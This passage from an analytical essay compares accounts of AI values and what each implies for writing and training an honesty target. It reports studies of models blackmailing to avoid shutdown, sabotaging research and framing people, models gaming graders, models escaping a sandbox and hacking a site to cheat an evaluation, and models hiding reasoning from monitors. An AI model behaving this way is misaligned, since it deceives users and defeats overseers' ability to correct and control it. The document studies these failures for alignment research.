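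A learned rule for switching between characters is the hardest case for neatly dividing a model into prior-like weights and value-like characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to make Alice lie, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, so that Bob truthfully says he doesn't know. The user is misled either way, but in the second case neither character lies, and the concealment comes entirely from the switching rule in the weights. A developer who tested Alice and Bob separately would find both honest.

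## What each account implies for specifying an alignment target

The network that switches from Alice to Bob would obey an instruction never to lie, because Bob doesn't know anything about the 2024 Olympics, but the user would still be misled. So a developer who wants an honest model has to decide exactly what to ask for, and that depends partly on what honesty in a model is. An alignment target is the description of how a model should behave, or what it should value, that training aims at. Even for a target as uncontroversial as "Do not deceive users", people with different accounts of values would write different documents and use different training data and tests.

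### A limit on misleading replies

A deflationist sees no use in crediting a model with aims, so the target can't mention an intention to deceive. But it can still limit the output distribution. For example, the developer might require that fewer than one in a thousand replies in conversations about refunds contradict the model's answer to a neutral question about the same records.

The developer would train the model on truthful replies to requests that resemble real use as closely as possible, then test it on new requests from the same source. If one reply in a thousand were deceptive, a sample of 3,000 replies would include at least one deceptive reply about 95% of the time, so a sample with none is good evidence that the rate is lower. But this is evidence only about the kind of request in the sample.

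The model would fail in contexts that the data didn't cover, where it would write whatever its earlier training made probable. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) explains a real failure this way. In fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent a shutdown. Their safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, but in the dilemmas they acted as agents with tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the models treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and reverted to a "pretraining prior" about how an AI behaves in one. On this view, the natural remedy is to add training examples of agents with tools, or to change the stories about AI that the model learns from.

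### Honesty under stated conditions

A dispositionalist would specify the target as a list of conditionals. If a customer asks about a refund, the agent reports what the company owes, even if a lie would save the company money. If the customer draws a false conclusion from a true statement, the agent corrects it. On a broad account like Schwitzgebel's, the list would go beyond replies and also require the agent to check doubtful records and admit earlier mistakes.

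The data would include honest replies in formal and casual language, with and without commercial pressure, and with and without anyone checking, with each condition varied separately. The test would combine these conditions in new ways. An interpretationist would also ask whether "it aims to inform customers" predicts the agent's behavior better than the best description that doesn't mention aims.

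The typical failure is a disposition with the wrong trigger. If all the training examples of honesty came from chats, the model might be honest in chats but careless with the truth in reports it files for a colleague. The developer can vary only the conditions they have thought of, and a list of conditionals doesn't show which ones are missing.

### An end and its price

A functionalist would specify an end, in this case that customers have true beliefs about what the company owes them, and say how much it matters compared with other ends. It might matter more than the company's profits but less than another customer's privacy. The training data would be tasks in which the same end requires different actions, such as sending a letter or correcting a faulty record, and the reward would depend on what the customer believes afterward. Some tasks would include evidence that other agents lie,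 so that the model learns to stay truthful anyway.

Researchers would measure success with the tests of evidence, means and stakes. If they could find the internal state that represents a well-informed customer, they could also edit it and see whether the agent started working toward a different outcome.

Honesty might be only a means to another goal, as in the late copy of o3, which mostly kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Or the model might pursue a similar goal, such as making customers *feel* well informed. A flexible agent with a slightly wrong goal can do more damage than a bad habit, because it will look for another way when the usual one is blocked. Even with the right goal, an agent determined to inform a customer might send them a confidential file to prove its point. A functionalist target therefore also needs limits on means, which will look a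 lot like a deflationist's list of forbidden replies.

### A character who doesn't deceive

Under the persona selection model, training examples are evidence about which character is speaking, so the developer would specify the alignment target as a character. The document would describe what the Assistant is like, why it cares about not misleading people, and how it handles moments when the truth is awkward. The training data would include stories, background documents and conversations in which the Assistant explains itself. For each example, the developer would ask what sort of character would have written it. A reply in which the agent tells the truth *because the supervisor is reading* would teach the wrong character, even though the agent behaves correctly.

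To test the result, the developer would check that the same character appears under another name, outside the chat format and in the middle of a long coding task. If a different character answers in one of those settings, the training has failed there. It has also failed if the network misleads users by switching between honest characters, which testing each character alone would miss. A description can also bring in unwanted traits. For example, scrupulously honest people in fiction are often tactless, and some leak their employer's documents, so a character described as scrupulously honest may do the same.

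### Conduct and values in published targets

Developers' published targets don't follow any one of these accounts. A clause specifies conduct if a reader could check it against a transcript without knowing why the model acted. A clause that names what the model should care about, but leaves the actions open, specifies a value.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a draft published for comment in September, specifies both conduct and values. It is meant to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It bans certain actions and promotes a "humanist" mindset (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct,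 Emphasizes Human Control*). Both requirements specify conduct, since someone could check a log to see whether the model had stopped. The guiding idea, "people matter more than AI" (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct*), specifies a value. It favors a particular action only when the interests of people and AI systems conflict.

THE Journal adds that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A ranking like this falls between conduct and values. It works like the functionalist's weights, because it affects a model's behavior only when two priorities conflict. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it appeared, so nobody knows how a model trained on it would behave.

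Anthropic calls its target for Claude a constitution, and Kutasov and colleagues describe how the company turns it into training data. They divide it into sections, have Claude write difficult situations for each one, and then have Claude rewrite its replies to fit the relevant section as closely as possible. They also generate documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who live up to it. The constitution doesn't directly mention situations like the blackmail test, so a model trained on it has to work out the right action from general principles, as someone would when using a description of a character. The rewriting step instead uses the constitution as a standard for judging individual replies.

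*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, when it lists traits that people expect of models, such as honesty, privacy and neutrality. In such a list, "honesty" can mean either conduct or a value, depending on what the developer does with it. Arora and colleagues, who hold that AI systems lack the agency and beliefs of people, treat it as conduct and define an AI value as a behavioural trait that a model can express in text.

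Some passages may specify neither and instead tell the model what to believe about itself. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has described his company's code as a constitution of sorts for future models. eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Claude Consciousness Speculation 'Dangerous'* covers his criticism of Anthropic in a dispute over whether developers should write uncertainty about a model's consciousness into the documents that shape its behaviour. A deflationist would expect such a passage to affect little beyond the model's answers about consciousness. On a character-based account it could matter more widely, because what a character believes about itself may change how it responds to being told it will be shut down.

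### Where the recommendations diverge

For a model that only answers a business's refund questions in chat, the four approaches could produce nearly the same training set. Under all four, developers would include truthful replies, vary the wording, test on new requests and stop rewarding convincing falsehoods.

Suppose the company gives its agent a new job, negotiating with a supplier's AI agent over who pays for faulty goods. No customer takes part, but the supplier will publish the agent's figures next month, and customers will rely on them when deciding whether to claim. The agent could get better terms by understating the number of faults.

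| Account | What to expect from the agent | What to do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Deflationary | Whatever is usual in texts about negotiation, perhaps bluffing | Collect examples of honest negotiation between agents |
| Dispositional | Honesty if the trigger is a factual question, perhaps not if it is a customer's question | Find out which trigger the model has learned |
| Functionalist | Accurate figures, if it values well-informed customers and knows they will see the figures | Check that it knows who will read them |
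| Character-based | Accurate figures, if the Assistant is still the one speaking | Check whether talking to another agent brings out a different character |

The accounts also differ on whether training data should include the agent's reasons for acting. Two training sets could contain the same honest actions, with the agent giving its reasons in only one of them. A developer who cares only about the frequency of honest actions has no use for the reasons. On a functionalist account, the reasons indicate which end the action serves, and on a character-based account they help to identify the speaker. On either account, including them should improve the model's conduct in situations that the training set doesn't cover.

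### Training on actions and training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues ran a similar comparison. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in three kinds of fictional dilemma and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime. They then trained it further on different data.

| Further training | Size of the data | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
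| Similar dilemmas, with replies that avoid the wrong action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with replies that also reason about ethics | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

To get the replies with ethical reasoning, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt when Claude wrote the replies, then deleted the instruction before training. One instruction they tried began "You are deeply committed to honesty and strongly opposed to deception in all forms", which states a value. Another described conduct, telling Claude to present the relevant information and leave the final decision to humans. The most effective instruction combined several of these and covered both values and conduct.

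Every reply in the first two training sets avoided the wrong action, so the frequency of good conduct can't explain why one set left misconduct at 15% and the other cut it to 3%. A deflationist can answer that the reasons are also text. The model may have learned to write a paragraph of ethical reasoning, after which the decent action is the most likely continuation. An experimenter could test this by having the model issue commands to its tools without writing anything else. If misconduct came back, that would support the deflationist's explanation. If it stayed low, the training must have changed something that doesn't depend on writing the reasons out.

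The advice data resembled the test less, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only recommended what to do. They still worked about as well as a dataset 28 times the size that did resemble the test, and the resulting model did best on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour. Yuan and colleagues had found that models usually recommend honesty, but this left it unclear whether their advice is connected to what they do. Here, training on advice changed the model's actions, although it may have improved both advice and actions without the model's judgement guiding its actions on any particular occasion.

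The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution, misconduct stayed at 19%, so training on ethical dilemmas with sensible-sounding advice did very little by itself to reduce it. The rewritten replies differed from the drafts in many ways, and the experiment doesn't show which differences mattered.

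Other results are relevant to the character-based approach. Misconduct was much more common when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude, which suggests that safety training had improved a particular character more than the network as a whole. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These documents looked like ordinary web pages or fiction and included no demonstrations of an assistant at work.

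They also found that placing an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved replies, and *keeping* it there during training, reduced misconduct further. This reverses inoculation prompting, in which a request for bad code keeps the bad code from being evidence of a bad speaker. A decent reply despite an instruction to be ruthless is strong evidence of a decent speaker, so the persona selection model predicts the effect. But a deflationist could predict it too, since the training directly lowers the probability of bad conduct after the prompts that most encourage it.

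One measurement suggests the training had not fully worked. After learning about the constitution, models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that does very well on most of Anthropic's alignment tests. If a model describes Claude's honesty accurately but describes its own views differently, some of what it has learned is a belief about a character, like the detective's knowledge that the shopper wants butter.

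Kutasov and colleagues are somewhat reassured that models with better recall of the constitution also answered open questions more in line with it and blackmailed less. This suggests that the models were doing more than reciting it. However, the models differed in how much text about the constitution they were trained on, and more of this training could have improved recall and behavior separately.

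The gains lasted through reinforcement learning, but only on tasks designed to make the model less harmful. The researchers don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. Højmark and colleagues' results on o3 suggest why this matters for a target such as "do not deceive users". A model might be honest when reinforcement learning starts and strongly disposed to seek high scores when it ends. The three dilemmas also didn't directly test lying to a user, although framing someone for a crime comes close.

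### Learning a value or something that goes with it

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from another team at Anthropic, was less hopeful, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement in a statement of research plans, so it is less detailed than an experimental report. It doesn't contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the most obvious training data generalised badly. But they measured success on a few dilemmas and audits, while Lindsey's team also investigates misconduct that Anthropic didn't anticipate.

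One cause of poor generalisation is that training examples usually have more than one thing in common. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who explain the options at length, all of whom happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that has learned what the patient values will recommend a specialist who explains things well, but one that has learned the coincidence will recommend any family doctor.

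They built 12,000 test questions on this plan. Each prompt describes 5 to 40 past choices by one user, all favouring a moral value paired with a superficial feature, such as avoiding harm in formal language over justice in informal language. The last choice in the prompt swaps the pairing, and the model has to predict whether the user will pick avoiding harm in informal language or justice in formal language. Across nine models, the predictions followed the value only 30% of the time. Every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

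The past choices fit both rules equally well, as the café stories did, so they can't show that either prediction is wrong. The 30% measures the models' inductive bias, which favours the superficial feature. It also concerns predictions about somebody else, and a model could expect a stranger to care more about tone than about justice while having quite different priorities itself. But the models stayed below chance even when the researchers explicitly told them to go by the deeper value, which is harder to excuse because that instruction removes the ambiguity.

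The models learned from examples in a prompt, with their parameters fixed, so the result may not carry over to training. If it does, the developer of the refund agent can use it to choose training data. Suppose every honest reply in the training set is also formal. Ten times as many formal, honest replies wouldn't separate "be honest" from "be formal", because both rules fit all of them. A few hundred casual but honest replies, contrasted with formal but misleading ones, would separate the two rules.

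Arora and colleagues studied what else changes when a developer trains a model for a single value. They took four public datasets of paired replies in which a person or a model had marked one reply as better. They used a language model to label the values each reply expressed, then made a separate training set for each of 15 values, including honesty, empathy and, as a contrast, deception. They trained eight open models with direct preference optimisation to prefer the reply that expressed the chosen value.

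Arora and colleagues counted 31,483 pairs in which exactly one reply expressed honesty, and in 55% of them the honest reply was marked as worse. The labels are imperfect, and a reply may have lost for some other reason, such as admitting ignorance where the other reply gave a useful answer. Still, a developer who assumes that ordinary preference data rewards honesty could easily be wrong. Arora and colleagues reversed the preference in the pairs where the honest reply had lost, so over half of their honesty data taught models to prefer a reply that the original judges had rejected.

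Training for one value also led the models to express related values and sometimes contrasting ones. Training for positive values made the models safer, but training for any of the 15 values made their language more humanlike and made them more validating and sycophantic. Flattery is a common way to mislead people, so a target of "express honesty" might partly defeat a target of "do not deceive users". Arora and colleagues used a language model to judge whether essays and other texts on political issues expressed a value, but a text can sound candid and still contain falsehoods.

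These side effects are unsurprising on the character-based account, since traits come in bundles. Someone who treats the target as a list of separate dispositions would need to test for each effect individually.

A target that ranks values makes sense only for a model whose values have a stable order. Tim, a researcher who posted interim results on the Alignment Forum, tested whether models have such an order, using 43,960 questions from the 2025 paper *Stress testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*. Each question sets two values against each other. Tim fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking of 3,302 values to each model's replies, adjusting for questions that favour one side, and used it to predict which value would win on questions left out of the fitting.

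The ranking was right 88.1% of the time for xAI's Grok-4, 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini, where guessing would give 50%. The strength of preferences also varied widely. Both Grok-4 and GPT-4.1-mini ranked "dramatic craft" above "narrative restraint", but by 7.10 points for Grok-4 and 1.73 for GPT-4.1-mini. These gaps imply that, on a question that favors neither value, Grok-4 would choose dramatic craft over 99.9% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini about 85% of the time.

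The held-out questions were new but familiar in kind, because they came from the same collection. Tim therefore also used Petri, a program in which one AI agent holds long conversations with a model and another grades the transcripts. For the four models with the most predictable values, the rankings usually predicted which value would prevail in these conversations too. That test covered only 20 pairs of values, chosen because the rankings predicted large differences.

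In a further experiment, Tim rewrote borderline requests to appeal to values that a model ranked highly, but the models refused them about as often as before. He suggests that training has given models something like hard rules, which override their other values. The experiment only weakly supports this. One request asked for reasons why women are bad drivers, and the version for a model that valued "academic excellence" added that the user had just sat a calculus exam. Valuing academic excellence gives no reason to help with that request, so refusals would be unsurprising even without a hard rule.

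### Whether specifying conduct is enough

A developer might reasonably argue that the target should list the desired conduct and benchmarks should measure it, without settling what models value. A false statement about a refund harms the customer whatever caused it. Observers can also agree on whether a reply was false, whereas the same choices fit many combinations of rewards and priors.

Treating deception as a measurable fault has reduced it without requiring a theory of honesty. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten such faults, including deception. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods, and tried each one for about half an hour on a single processor, keeping whatever improved scores on safety benchmarks without much loss of ability. For deception and the other faults,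 the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in Petri's longer conversations, and on models more than four times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

The results have limits that bear on the argument. Anthropic notes that evaluations like Petri are only proxies for real-world misconduct, and that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Even a held-out benchmark contains only situations that someone thought of and could safely test.

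A list of conduct is always incomplete, and the model has to do something in the cases it omits. Even when a rule applies to every situation, such as "never deceive anyone", the developer can train and test the model in only some of them. Whether the model behaves well in the rest depends on how it generalises, and predicting that requires some view about why it behaved well in the tests.

The problem is worst where testing is impossible. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls a situation a "dangerous input" if an AI could successfully go rogue in it, and argues that the AI's motivations must keep it from doing so even then. Suppose one model always tells the truth and another lies only when a lie would put it permanently beyond anyone's control. The two behave identically in every test a responsible developer would run, so running more of those tests can't distinguish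 them. Simulating the dangerous case may help, but only if the model can't detect the simulation.

A model can easily act in ways that a list of rules doesn't cover. Hürriyet Daily News reports that, in July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code, to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. Few people would have thought to write a rule about that particular platform. Someone who already suspected the models of pursuing scores by any available means would have had reason to expect this kind of trouble, though that is much easier to say in hindsight.

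A defender of the conduct-only approach can answer that developers don't need to predict everything if they watch a model closely and correct what they find. This works for many faults, but less well for deception, because a successful lie looks like an honest reply. Monitoring is also getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that AI systems have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. His team now puts more effort into reading models' internal activity, partly to find out what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved.

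The reply is convincing, although it doesn't show that models have real values. A developer can settle for quasi-values, or for any other description that predicts behavior in untested situations better than a list of past behavior does. Whatever their philosophical views, developers can hardly avoid drawing that much of a distinction between values and priors.

Specifying only values would be just as risky, because a model may learn a coincidental feature instead of the value, and nobody can yet reliably check which it has learned. A rule about conduct is easier to train and enforce when the developer can foresee a case and recognise a violation. The refund agent's target could therefore include a flat rule against telling customers that nothing is due when the records show a refund. For cases that nobody listed, it could also explain why it matters that customers believe what is true.

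The target must then specify what the agent should do when the rule and the reason conflict. Suppose the company orders the agent to quote only the official records, and the agent can see from a customer's receipt that the records are wrong. Under a requirement like the one in Microsoft's draft, to fail a task rather than work around the rules, the agent should stop and pass the customer to a member of staff. An agent that simply valued informed customers might break its instructions and tell the customer about the mistake. Neither agent deceives anyone, so the developer can't tell which one to train from the target "do not deceive users" alone.
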